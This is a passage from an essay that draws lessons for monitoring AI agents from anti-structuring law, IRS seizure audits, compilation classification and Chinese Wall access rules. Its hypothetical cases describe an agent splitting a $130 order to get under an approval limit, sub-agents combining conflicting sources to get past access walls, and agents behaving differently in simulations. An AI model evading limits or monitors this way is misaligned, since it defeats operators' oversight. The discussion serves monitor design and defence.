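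Pooling matters when one AI agent delegates parts of a task to sub-agents. The closest legal parallel is FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), about a money transmitter that worked through local agents (people or businesses). A customer gave $7,000 in cash to one local agent and $7,000 to another on the same day. Neither agent knew of the other payment, but the transmitter knew of both, so it had to file a currency transaction report. It made no difference whether the money went to one recipient or two.

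That duty followed from what the transmitter knew, and the ruling sets no standard for how hard it should have looked. The casino rule goes further. Under § 1021.313 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a casino is deemed to know what any employee learns on the job, including by examining its books, records and logs. This standard suits a company that runs several agents. Its software can log every sub-agent's tool calls in one place and total them automatically, so the company has less excuse than a bank with paper records for not knowing the sum. Totalling the calls would be harder if a user hired agents from several providers, each with its own logs. The aggregation rule doesn't cover transactions at different banks either, which is why the structuring offence applies to the customer.

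The D.C. Circuit objected that pooling would unfairly punish a company for fraud that nobody in it had committed. That objection applies less to a monitor that adds up two sub-agents' payments and blocks the second, because the block isn't a punishment and can be justified even if neither sub-agent is guilty.

Pooling would be misleading evidence of purpose, though. Suppose a planning agent knows about a $100 approval limit, and a sub-agent that doesn't know about it divides a $130 order in two because the parts will arrive sooner. Neither agent divided the order because of the limit. An operator who combined the first agent's knowledge with the second's action and concluded that they were evading approval would be making the inference that courts reject as pooled intent.

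### Finding an agent's purpose

Agents often have practical reasons to split work. A tool may accept only small files, or several short jobs may finish sooner than one long one. The Senate committee's exemption for people who split cash "for any other reasons" would cover these cases, but they are hard to distinguish from evasion. Banks look for patterns such as repeated deposits just under $10,000, so they end up suspecting some honest customers.

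Ratzlaf's case suggests better evidence than the amounts alone. Casino and bank staff had told him about the reports, and he cancelled purchases that would have triggered one. Similarly, if an agent's trace shows a blocked purchase of $130 followed a minute later by two of $65 for the same goods, the agent had learned of the limit and changed its behaviour in response. The same two purchases would be much weaker evidence if no earlier purchase had been blocked and the agent's instructions did not mention the limit. A monitor therefore needs a record of what the agent had read and which attempts had failed, as well as the completed purchases.

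An operator can also run an experiment that a prosecutor cannot. It can give copies of the agent the same task in a simulated shop, with a limit of $100 in some runs, $150 in others and none in the rest. If the agent usually splits the $130 order under the $100 limit and rarely does so otherwise, the limit is causing the split. Each condition needs many runs because the same agent may take different steps each time. An agent might also behave differently if it recognised the simulation. Even if the limit causes the split, the agent may not intend to evade it. It might believe that its operator wanted two purchases within the limit.

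Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and a note such as "split the order so that it doesn't need approval" would be strong evidence of intent. The absence of such a note would be weak evidence against intent, because the text a model generates need not describe what led to its tool call. A person's account can also be false. The First Circuit observed that direct evidence of wilfulness is rare and that juries usually infer it from the facts. It seems sensible to infer an agent's intent in the same way, treating its explanation as one fact among several.

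Purpose also matters in criminal law for deciding whom to punish and for warning everyone else. The argument in *Ratzlaf* was largely about fairness to people who hadn't known they were committing a crime. A prison sentence can't deter an agent as it can a person, and an operator can correct an agent's instructions or withdraw a tool without proving that the agent deserves it. The operator can therefore act on weaker evidence than a court could. Purpose is still worth investigating because it helps predict what the agent will do next. An agent that splits orders for faster delivery will probably stop if a single order arrives just as fast, while one that splits them to avoid approval may look for another way to avoid it.

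Telling the agent that splitting to avoid a limit is forbidden would remove the excuse that Ratzlaf relied on. The Treasury proposed that banks give their customers a similar warning, but withdrew the proposal in 1989. The warning takes only one line in an agent's instructions. It also draws attention to the limit, although an agent that encounters the limit in its work will learn about it anyway.

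The purpose may belong to someone other than the agent. Ratzlaf later gave three people cash to buy more checks for less than $10,000 each. If they didn't know why, only he had the purpose of evading the reporting requirement. Similarly, a user might ask an agent to place five separate $90 orders to keep a purchase from going to a manager, and the agent might simply do as it was told. A monitor that reads only the agent's actions and reasoning would find nothing wrong with the agent's motives, so it also has to examine the user's requests to find the purpose. The purpose could also be the operator's, if a company divides work among sub-agents so that none of them triggers a check required by a regulator. The company's own monitor is then unlikely to report it, and an outside auditor would need the logs.

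The response depends on who devised the split. A company can deter users from evading its approval process by suspending those who do, and a regulator can deter operators with fines. If the agent devised the split itself, whoever runs it has to change the agent or its tools.

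## Detecting structuring and the cost of false suspicion

Banks can't observe a customer's purpose, so they look for the patterns that structuring tends to leave. The simplest check is a running total of each customer's cash for the day, which lets a bank apply the aggregation rule. Software can keep this total without anyone having to suspect the customer.

The total starts again each business day, so it misses cash spread over several days. Suspicious activity reports are meant to cover this gap. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank must file one if transactions add up to at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they are designed to evade a cash report. Each bank chooses its own monitoring rules, which should fit its products, locations and customers. It might have software flag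 anyone who makes three cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 each within ten days. An employee then looks at the customer's business and history and decides whether to report. The bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects facts that may call for a report, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

Customers can also spread cash over several banks, and no single bank's total would show this. US law lets registered institutions share information about possible money laundering. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than 7,200 registered institutions, and it counts about 65,500 suspicious activity reports that mentioned such sharing. Those reports were 1.4% of the year's 4.8 million, so nearly all the reports seem to have relied on what one institution could see.

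### Money split among many accounts

Smurfing moves a sum through many people or accounts in small parts. Suppose one account sends $9,000 to each of 20 others, and each of them sends the money on to the same final account. Each intermediary receives one payment and makes one. The pattern is much easier to see in a graph, where each account is a point and each payment is an arrow, because the graph shows 20 separate paths from one sender to one receiver.

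*AutoAudit* (2020) tested a program that searches for this shape in a set of accounting records and a data set from a Czech bank. The researchers inserted the smurfing patterns themselves, connecting a randomly chosen sender and receiver through 10 to 50 intermediaries. In the accounting data, they also deleted any dealings between the intermediaries. They then added decoys with more intermediaries or more dealings among them, and ran the test ten times for each number of intermediaries. The program found the patterns with nearly 100% accuracy. A simple rule that picked the group with the most intermediaries did worst, as expected, since some decoys had more.

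This is good evidence that the program can find the shape its developers had in mind, but weak evidence that it can find real launderers. In the Czech data, any two customer accounts had a 0.05% chance of dealing with each other. Fifty intermediaries form 1,225 pairs, so on average fewer than one pair would deal with each other. But real intermediaries may be relatives or colleagues who pay each other for other reasons. Lawful payments can have the same shape, for example when a factory pays 50 workers who rent from one landlord.

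Researchers insert patterns because confirmed examples are scarce. A bank knows which customers it reported but seldom learns which of them committed a crime. A program trained on past reports would imitate the bank's analysts, including their mistakes.

In *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent method that expresses an account's risk of smurfing as a single score. The score depends on the structure of the account's second-order network, which consists of the accounts it deals with and the accounts that those deal with in turn. They tested the method's speed on large random networks and its performance on two open-source data sets. They also designed the score to be interpretable, which helps an analyst decide whether a high score has an innocent explanation.

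### Seizures based on deposit patterns

The best record of what happens when authorities act on such patterns comes from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). IRS criminal investigators could seize money they suspected had been structured and keep it through civil forfeiture, which doesn't require convicting the owner. Judges issued seizure warrants on probable cause, a much lower standard than proof.

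TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined a random sample of 306 investigations from the fiscal years 2012 to 2014. The auditors dropped five that didn't meet their criteria and couldn't determine the source of the money in another 23. They classified the other 278 as follows:

| What the auditors found | Investigations |
|---|---|
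| Money from an illegal source, or involved in other illegal activity | 26 |
| Money from a legal source, with a tax violation | 21 |
| Money from a legal source, with no violation except the alleged structuring | 231 |

The money came from a legal source in 252 of the 278 cases (91%). Most of those 252 cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. In the 231 cases with no other violation, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

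The auditors also had usable documents from 235 investigations showing how investigators had justified a seizure:

| Content of the documents | Share of investigations |
|---|---|
| Transactions of between $9,000 and $10,000 | 89% |
| Transactions on consecutive days | 86% |
| Several transactions on the same day | 64% |
| Interviews with bank employees about what the customer knew | 40% |
| Cash reports that the bank had filed after adding up a day's transactions | 37% |
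| Some transactions above $10,000 | 29% |
| An interview with the owner before the seizure | 3% |

Some of this evidence weighed against a suspicion of structuring. An owner who sometimes deposited more than $10,000 at once was apparently not always worried about reports. Where the bank had added up the transactions and filed a report, the government already had the information that structuring is supposed to hide.

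Investigators usually questioned the owners after taking the money. In 54 of the 229 interviews that the auditors could read, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that led the business to keep its transactions under $10,000. In 43 of these cases, the auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation.

The 91% is not a false-alarm rate, though. In 141 of the 229 interviews, or 62%, the owner knew that larger transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions below $10,000 on purpose. These admissions are somewhat harder to weigh because investigators had told only five of the 229 owners about rights such as the right to remain silent. Still, many of the people who made them had probably committed the offence, which applies even to legally earned money. But the agency's own manual said the purpose of its seizure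 programme was to disrupt criminal enterprises. By that standard, the investigators were right in 26 of 278 cases, or 9%, and in 17% if tax violations count. The same method can therefore look fairly accurate or very inaccurate depending on what it is supposed to find. A monitor for agents could likewise be good at recognising split purchases without being good at recognising which ones are harmful.

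One of the owners was Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa. The New York Times reported in October 2014 that the tax agency had taken almost $33,000 from her account without charging her with a crime. She said her mother had told her that keeping deposits below $10,000 saved the bank paperwork. The government dropped the case that December.

A judge decided only one of the 252 legal-source cases in the audit. It concerned $59,675.03 in an account at Fifth Third Bank, and the owner won because the government had missed a 90-day deadline for filing its complaint.

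### Limits on seizures

On October 17, 2014, shortly before the newspaper report, the tax agency stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, unless there were exceptional circumstances and a senior official approved. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring had already fallen from 241 in 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they fell to 22 in 2015. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. From June 2016 the tax agency sent about 1,861 letters telling owners how to ask for forfeited money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit.

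TIGTA thought this was too little for the 231 owners in its sample. It wanted the agency to return the money without waiting for petitions, because some owners might be reluctant to deal with the government again. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes a reply from Richard Weber, the agency's head of criminal investigation, who said that the programme had never violated the law because the law doesn't distinguish between legal and illegal sources. Weber was right about the law, but he didn't address the auditors' complaint that the programme had missed its own target.

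An agency can reverse a policy, so Congress put the limit into law with the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The tax agency may now seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or someone structured it to conceal another crime. The agency must also make a good-faith effort to find and notify the owners within 30 days, and owners can ask for a prompt court hearing. The act applies only to that agency, and structuring lawful money is still an offence. Congress restricted what investigators could do about a suspicious pattern but did not change how they detect one.

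### Reports near the threshold

The October 2025 guidance addresses an earlier stage, the bank's decision to report. FinCEN and the federal banking regulators wrote that one or more transactions near $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a suspicious activity report. The bank needs some reason to suspect evasion. It doesn't have to document a decision not to report, or carry out a separate review of a customer it has already reported. Banks may still use automated monitoring.

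None of this changed the law, but it may change banks' habits. Treliant, a consultancy, advised banks to consider whether their structuring reports were "overly-defensive" and whether their analysts could tell evasion from legitimate transactions that happen to be near $10,000. Banks have good reason to be defensive, because FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a senior Treasury official called it inefficient and unnecessary to spend time and money reporting structuring data about legitimate businesses.

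Suspicious activity reports rose from 4.3 million in the 2022 fiscal year to 4.8 million in 2025, and cash reports rose from 20.6 million to 21.5 million. The guidance came out just after the 2025 fiscal year ended, so these figures can't show whether it has had any effect.

Investigators do use the reports. FinCEN says that 11.7% of the criminal investigations the tax agency opened in 2025 began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act. About nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report and only 9.2% with a cash report, even though banks file more than four times as many cash reports. Courts also convicted 2,795 people investigated by the FBI who were connected to reports of either kind, though the reports may not have helped to catch them. The people under investigation in five FBI programmes appeared in at most about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or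 0.4%. Other agencies use the reports too, but most of the reports probably never lead to a finding of guilt or innocence.

Many lawmakers want to raise the $10,000 threshold. US prices have risen more than eightfold since 1970, so the threshold now covers far more ordinary business. A House bill would raise it to $30,000, adjust it for inflation every five years, and raise the minimum for suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000. A committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 24 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) and sent it to the full House in March (U.S. Congress, *H. R. 1799*, 2026). Senators had proposed the same increases in October 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). Supporters also tried to attach the increases to the annual defence bill (America's Credit Unions, *Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA*).

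FinCEN left reporting thresholds out of its 2026 proposal to reform banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. A June letter published by the House Financial Services Committee (2026) called the omission deeply disappointing. In mid-September the $10,000 threshold still applied, but PYMNTS reported that the Treasury was working on an increase.

With a $30,000 threshold, a shop that takes $9,000 a day would no longer look suspicious, but a car dealer who regularly deposits $28,000 might. Fewer customers would regularly deposit amounts just under the threshold, so false suspicion would probably become less common. The government would also lose its reports on cash transactions between $10,000 and $30,000.

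In testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the banking industry asked for a different change, the elimination of the aggregation requirement. Two deposits of $6,000 at one bank on the same day would then need no cash report, and the bank would have to judge whether the customer was trying to evade one. That would replace adding up deposits with judging their purpose, and most of the mistakes come from such judgements. An operator of agents should be reluctant to do the same, because software can keep a running total with very little computation.

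### Base rates for agents

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, of which 100 contain a forbidden combination, and the monitor flags 90% of the bad runs and 1% of the good ones. It correctly flags 90 runs and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good runs. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about one in 112.

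In general, if *b* is the share of runs that are bad, *d* the share of bad runs caught and *f* the share of good runs wrongly flagged, then the share of flags that are right is

*bd*/(*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For a million runs with 100 bad ones, this gives:

| Bad runs caught | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
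| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Cutting false alarms greatly improves the share of flagged runs that are bad, while catching every bad run hardly changes it. A false-alarm rate of 1% is optimistic for a monitor that reads whole traces, since *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* measured 11.8% for one such monitor.

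The result depends just as much on how common violations are. If 10,000 of the million runs were bad, the first monitor in the table would raise 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 false alarms, so nearly half its flags would be right. An operator can't know how common violations are without reviewing randomly chosen runs, including ones the monitor didn't flag. If one run in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three bad runs, so a good estimate requires reviewing many runs.

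### Review in stages

A bank's software flags a customer, an employee reviews the flag, and investigators may later look at the report. Each stage examines fewer cases more closely. Suppose the company runs a second check on its 10,089 flagged runs, and this check also catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. That leaves 81 correct flags and about 100 false alarms. At ten minutes each, a person can review them in about 30 hours instead of almost 1,700. But the second check misses nine bad runs that the first one caught, bringing the total missed to 19.

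This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both use only the amounts, an office that often buys three things for $90 will set off both. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as whether a limit had blocked the agent earlier in the run. The seizure documents contained some evidence of this kind, such as a teller who remembered a customer cancelling a transaction because it needed a report.

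The tax agency's main mistake was to impose a severe consequence at an early stage. Investigators seized money largely because of deposit patterns, which can leave a business unable to pay its suppliers, whereas a bank's report leaves the customer's money where it is. For agents, a first flag could trigger only the second check and the retention of the full trace. If the second check also flags the run, the software could pause the agent before its next irreversible action and ask the user for an explanation. The operator would withdraw a tool or suspend a user only after a person confirms the violation.

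Asking first is much easier with agents than it was for the tax investigators, who worried that owners would move the money. A user might explain that a supplier's website limits the size of each order, and the operator could check. But pauses should be rare. Users of Claude Code already approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and they would probably approve pauses just as readily if 99% were false alarms.

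Staged review is also slow, which is a bigger problem for agents than for cash. A bank can file a report a month after a deposit and still help an investigation, but an agent can email a customer list in a second, and nobody can recall it. The operator therefore needs a check fast enough to run before each irreversible action, and will have to accept more mistakes from that check. Review after the fact suits actions the operator can reverse, such as edits to a file with saved earlier versions.

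Banks also have an easier pattern to look for, because they watch one kind of action measured in one unit and can see that a $9,900 deposit is close to the limit. A series of emails or changes to a program has no equivalent of "just under $10,000". The methods for finding structuring therefore carry over well to an agent's spending, refunds and data exports, where an operator can set a numerical limit, but poorly to most of its other work.

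Operators also can't learn from finance what error rates to expect. Since so few suspicions end in a finding either way, nobody can calculate how often banks are wrong, and the figures leave out customers whom no bank suspected. An operator can do better because it has the whole trace and wrote the policy. Its reviewers can establish whether a total exceeded a limit or a file contained restricted rows, and use the answers to measure how often the monitor is wrong. Establishing why an agent split an order will be much harder, so any error rate they calculate for a rule about purpose will be uncertain.

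## Classifying a compilation of unclassified facts

An official deciding whether a set of harmless facts gives away a secret must judge what a well-informed reader could work out from them. The official has no formula for this, whereas a bank can add up deposits and a database can treat salary totals as equations.

Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs how the US executive branch classifies information, lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not. The association or relationship must also meet the ordinary standards for classification. It must fall within one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence methods, and an official with the authority to classify must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably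 be expected to cause. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified.

The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) issued a notice about appeals under it. ISOO still lists a 2017 notice on compilations as current. According to ISOO's *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance*, that notice outlines when a compilation needs an original classification decision, which only senior officials and people with delegated authority may make.

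### A list of project titles

Suppose a navy laboratory does secret research but publishes the titles of its new projects, each of which is unclassified:

| Year | New projects |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Durability of hull paint; Corrosion in harbour cranes; Cooling batteries in sealed compartments |
| 2024 | Durability of hull paint, phase 2; Cooling batteries in sealed compartments, phase 2; Bearings for low-noise pumps |
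| 2025 | Bearings for low-noise pumps, phase 2; Removing carbon dioxide from small cabins; Buoyancy control for small vessels |

A reader learns little from any one title, since batteries often need cooling and many machines have noisy pumps. Someone with the whole list can see that the laboratory has moved from paint and cranes towards the parts of a small, quiet submarine.

An official could classify this list if the submarine programme is itself a proper secret and no single title reveals it. If one project had been called "Quiet propulsion for small submarines", the list would add nothing to that title, and section 1.7(e) would not apply. The dates also matter, because a reader of an alphabetical list without years couldn't tell which subjects were new.

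### Quist's objection

The Department of Defense has classified lists of this kind. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, thought this was a mistake, because an adversary who can obtain every title can also make the list. Classifying the list then costs money without protecting anything. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, added that people take classification less seriously when it covers things that nobody can keep secret.

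The argument relies on a Department of Energy principle that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. If someone cuts a secret photograph into puzzle pieces, at least one important piece has to stay secret, or anyone could assemble the picture. So if a set of unclassified titles reveals a secret, it was a mistake to leave every title unclassified, and the remedy is to classify some of them.

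Quist also argued that, by definition, releasing an unclassified item does no damage, and that any number of zeros add up to zero. This argument is much weaker, because items that are harmless separately can be damaging together, like the two totals that exposed Dodd's salary.

Quist's remedy does not specify which titles to classify. The advice is to assume the reader is an expert who already knows everything related that the government has released. The choice then depends on the order of release, as it does in query auditing. "Cooling batteries in sealed compartments" was harmless in 2023, and the later title about small cabins may have revealed the programme. If the laboratory had published them in the opposite order, it might have needed to withhold the battery title instead.

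When the items in a compilation are interchangeable, there may be no sensible number at which it should become classified. The later chapter *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a revised version of Quist's report, includes a puzzle from 1982 in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody could say what that meant for a list of 23 silos, or of 498 or 499. Real guidance had the same defect, classifying inventories of some communications security equipment once they were "substantially complete", which could mean 75% or 99%. An employee applying that guidance would in effect set the threshold without the authority to do so.

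The Atomic Energy Commission had a better answer for quantities. A 1959 bulletin noted that individual shipping records might show too little material to matter, while enough of them together would reveal a significant total. Officials were therefore to classify enough of the records that nobody could collect a revealing number from the rest. If a plant has 200 records and 150 would give away its output, they would have to classify at least 51. (Even this is rough. Someone who knew that there had been 200 shipments could take the 149 open records and scale up.)

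Quist's objection also assumes that an adversary can collect the items without anyone noticing. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major combat units, and an Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Army to release the ratings, reasoning that different people could ask for one unit each. The Army replied that it would have spotted such a series "at a very early stage" and refused. In effect, it was claiming to audit queries across users. The trial judge wasn't convinced, but the appeals court sided with the Army. Quist thinks this was mostly because generals had sworn that the Army always treated the ratings as classified. After first refusing the reporter, the Army had also adopted Quist's remedy by changing its regulation to classify even a single unit's ratings.

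### Expert judgement and effort

One reply to Quist is that compilers often add information. A specialist who picks the reliable measurements out of a hundred conflicting ones adds expert judgment, unlike a clerk who copies the owners of plots of land onto a map. Quist accepts that a compilation can be classified when the added information is itself secret, or becomes secret when joined to the rest. Even a small addition can be enough. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, the fact that a list is complete, or that it represents an official evaluation, may be classified.

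The courts applied something like this in *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), a case about a list of policy studies ordered since January 1969. Many of the titles were unclassified, but the list dated them and put them in order. The government argued that foreign analysts could use it to see what had worried the president and when. The judge allowed the government to withhold the whole list, but left open a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order.

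This reply partly succeeds. If the navy laboratory publishes its own list, readers learn that the list is complete, which they could not be sure of if they had collected the titles themselves. But the reply supports less secrecy than the Defense Department wanted, because only what the list adds to the individual titles justifies classifying it. An adversary may also have specialists who can make the same selection.

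The other reply is that compiling takes work. Officials already classify some scientific data that an adversary could produce independently, so that the adversary has to use its own people and money to produce it. Quist considers extending this practice to any compilation that took substantial effort. One possible standard Quist mentions is 15 person-years, a Manhattan Project guideline for deciding what to declassify.

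Quist rejects the extension because producing scientific data takes expertise while compiling takes only labour, and because most US courts did not count labour when deciding whether a compilation deserved copyright. Neither reason is very convincing. An adversary short of staff has to do 15 person-years of work either way, and copyright protects authors from copying, which has little to do with what an enemy can find out. The effort argument was better than Quist allowed, at least in 1991. In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), an appeals court treated availability as relevant. It accepted that the department could classify bulletins listing its technical reports, but sent the case back for findings on several facts, including whether many of the entries were also in a catalogue held by public libraries. But the effort argument holds only while compiling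 takes a lot of labour.

### The mosaic theory in court

The mosaic theory extends the same reasoning to single facts. It usually comes up when someone sues for information and the government refuses to release something that looks harmless.

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the suspected interception of their messages by the National Security Agency. The appeals court let the government refuse to say whether it had intercepted any, because a list of who had and hadn't been targeted could show foreign analysts what the agency was watching. The court compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" out of thousands of seemingly innocuous pieces, in a passage Quist quotes.

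*CIA v. Sims* (1985) concerned a request for the names of researchers and institutions involved in MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources, and the institutions' names because an observer might use them to identify the researchers. The court added that judges should defer heavily to the director of central intelligence because he knew the whole picture and they did not.

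David Pozen criticised this line of cases in a 2005 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. Pozen accepted that the theory is essentially valid, since adversaries do combine facts, but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove. An agency can claim that a fact would be dangerous in combination with others without knowing, or without saying, which others the adversary has. If it withholds the fact and nothing bad happens, nobody can tell whether the secrecy worked or the fact was harmless. Almost any fact could belong to some mosaic, so agencies can use the argument to withhold almost anything. Pozen found that they had used it more aggressively after September 11, 2001, and urged judges to examine it more closely than precedent required.

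As written, section 1.7(e) is stricter, because an official must have a particular association in mind and be able to describe the damage. But the instruction to leave doubtful cases unclassified creates no rights that a court can enforce. According to the Federation of American Scientists, classification by compilation is open to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

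A monitor built on a language model could produce the same kind of claim. It might flag an agent for opening a staff directory because a directory could help someone plan a burglary, and no reviewer could show that the flag was wrong. An operator can avoid this by requiring every flag to identify the other actions in the combination and the policy they break together. The reviewer can then look for those actions in the trace. A judge in a mosaic case usually can't make a similar check, because the missing pieces, if they exist, are in a foreign government's files.

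Language models may also make some mosaic claims testable. An official could give a capable model only the nine project titles and ask what the laboratory is building. If the model names the submarine in most of 20 attempts, the list reveals the secret. If it never does, that is weaker evidence that the list is safe, since an adversary may know things the model doesn't.

### Inference and aggregation in databases

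Multilevel databases store information at several classification levels and show each user only what they are cleared to see. Their designers had to implement rules about combinations of facts in software. Teresa Lunt argued in *Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies* (1989) that people were confusing two different problems.

An inference problem arises when a user can deduce a secret fact from facts classified at a lower level. Suppose it is secret that an engineer named Lee works on the submarine, but any user of the database can see that Lee's office is room 12 and that room 12 belongs to the submarine project. The designer can block the deduction by making one of the two lower-level facts secret, without assessing the database as a whole.

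In an aggregation problem, the collection is secret even though the individual items are not. A security agency might give out any employee's telephone number on request but classify the full directory, which shows how large the agency is and how it is organised. Classifying a few numbers would not help much, and classifying all of them would stop people from phoning each other. Lunt thought many supposed aggregation problems were inference problems, which designers could solve by labelling the data better. This is close to Quist's view that a revealing compilation usually means an item has been wrongly labelled.

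For true aggregation, a designer can store the whole directory as secret and release entries one at a time up to some limit. The database must then track how many entries each person has received, which was a serious obstacle when records were kept on paper. Quist illustrates the problem with a rule for information that is already classified. Suppose that disclosing a Confidential item does one unit of damage and disclosing a Secret item does 100. A collection of 100 different Confidential items should then be Secret. An employee cleared only for Confidential material reads one report containing 60 such items and another containing 50 different ones. Each report is permitted, but the employee now knows 110 items, which together are Secret. The security office would have to upgrade the employee's clearance or record a breach, and such cases would arise constantly. Quist considered the rule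 sound in theory but probably impractical.

### The Chinese Wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), by David Brewer and Michael Nash, presents a model in which an analyst's access depends on what they have already read. It follows the practice of financial firms, where an analyst who has seen one client's secrets must not see a competitor's. The model keeps each company's confidential files together and groups competing companies into conflict classes. An analyst may open a company's files if they have already read some of that company's files or have read nothing from any company in its class.

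For example, a firm might advise Harbour Bank, Northern Oil and Southern Oil. The two oil companies are in the same class because they compete, and the bank is the only member of another class.

| Files the analyst has read | Harbour Bank | Northern Oil | Southern Oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Harbour Bank | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Northern Oil | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
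| Harbour Bank and Southern Oil | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

Southern Oil's files are no more sensitive than Northern Oil's. A new analyst may choose either, and the choice rules out the other.

Limits on reading aren't enough by themselves. Suppose Anna has read the files of Northern Oil and the bank, while Ben has read those of Southern Oil and the bank. If Anna copies a fact about Northern Oil into the bank's file, Ben can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that people may write to a company's file only if they have no access to another company's confidential files. This stops Anna from writing to either company's file, which would make an analyst's job very difficult. Brewer and Nash ease the restriction by letting everyone read sanitised information, which is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from.

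The firm needs at least two analysts, because nobody may read the files of both oil companies. In general, a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class. The model also can't stop Anna and Ben from telling each other what they have read.

### Walls around an agent

These rules are easier to apply to an agent than to an analyst. The software that carries out the tool calls can record every file the agent opens and check that record before each new request. It can also count Quist's 110 items if someone has marked which items are different.

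Delegation between the advisory and trading agents that Kaptein and colleagues describe counts as writing, so under a Chinese Wall the advisory agent could no longer send the trading agent anything after opening the confidential deal data.

The same rule would be too restrictive for Hossain and colleagues' invoice agent, which could send the auditor nothing after reading the raw invoices, not even the totals. The operator would have to provide a separate tool that calculates the totals, and treat its output as sanitised. Information-flow tracking, which follows labels on data through later steps, can be more selective.

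A wall should also track the history of the task or the user, rather than of each sub-agent. If every sub-agent started with an empty history, an agent could send one to read Northern Oil's files and another to read Southern Oil's, then combine their replies. Unlike Anna, though, an agent can start again with no memory of what it read. If the new run also has no access to the earlier run's files, it has no information about Northern Oil and can safely read about Southern Oil, unless the same person receives the results of both runs.

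Someone still has to decide which data sources conflict. A company with 40 sources has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three. Conflict classes reduce the work, since putting ten competitors in one class covers all 45 of their pairs. But a class can express only the rule that a user may have no more than one of its members. Two of the laboratory's titles are harmless together but six are revealing, so the rule for them has to count how many a user has.

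*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) calls the problem aggregation inference. An agent has permission to read every source it uses, but its combined answer may contain something the user has no permission to know. Tallam says this is harder with agents than with older systems, partly because a neural network combines the sources in a way nobody has formally described. The agent may also find new sources as it works, so the operator can't list them beforehand, and the user may never learn which ones contributed.

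Tallam, of the company Kamiwaza AI, regards the problem as unsolved in general and proposes requirements instead of a tested design. One is that operators must be able to state which combinations of sources a user may receive, and that the software must enforce this before it delivers the answer. This moves the check from when the agent reads files to when it delivers an answer. An agent could then read two conflicting files and still deliver an answer based on only one of them, so the check would interrupt legitimate work less often. But enforcing the rule requires determining which sources the answer is based on, which is much harder than checking which files the agent opened.

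Shutting off a source can also mislead the user. In one of Tallam's examples, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The agent that gathers documents can't open a restricted workspace containing a memo about one such liability. The analyst may be entitled to a partial summary, but it shouldn't look complete. A note that a restricted source is missing would solve this, but it would also reveal that the source exists, much like the refusal in *Causality Laundering*.

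Tallam also reports a fault in a commercial platform, which silently fell back to global access when it failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace. A wall that depends on history can fail in the same way, because an empty history permits everything. If the record of what an agent has read goes missing, the software must refuse access.

### Compiling for less than three dollars

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with little more than someone's name and employer and assembles a profile from public traces. More than 90% of the facts in its profiles were accurate. Each profile took less than 10 minutes and cost less than $3, and the agent did better than human analysts.

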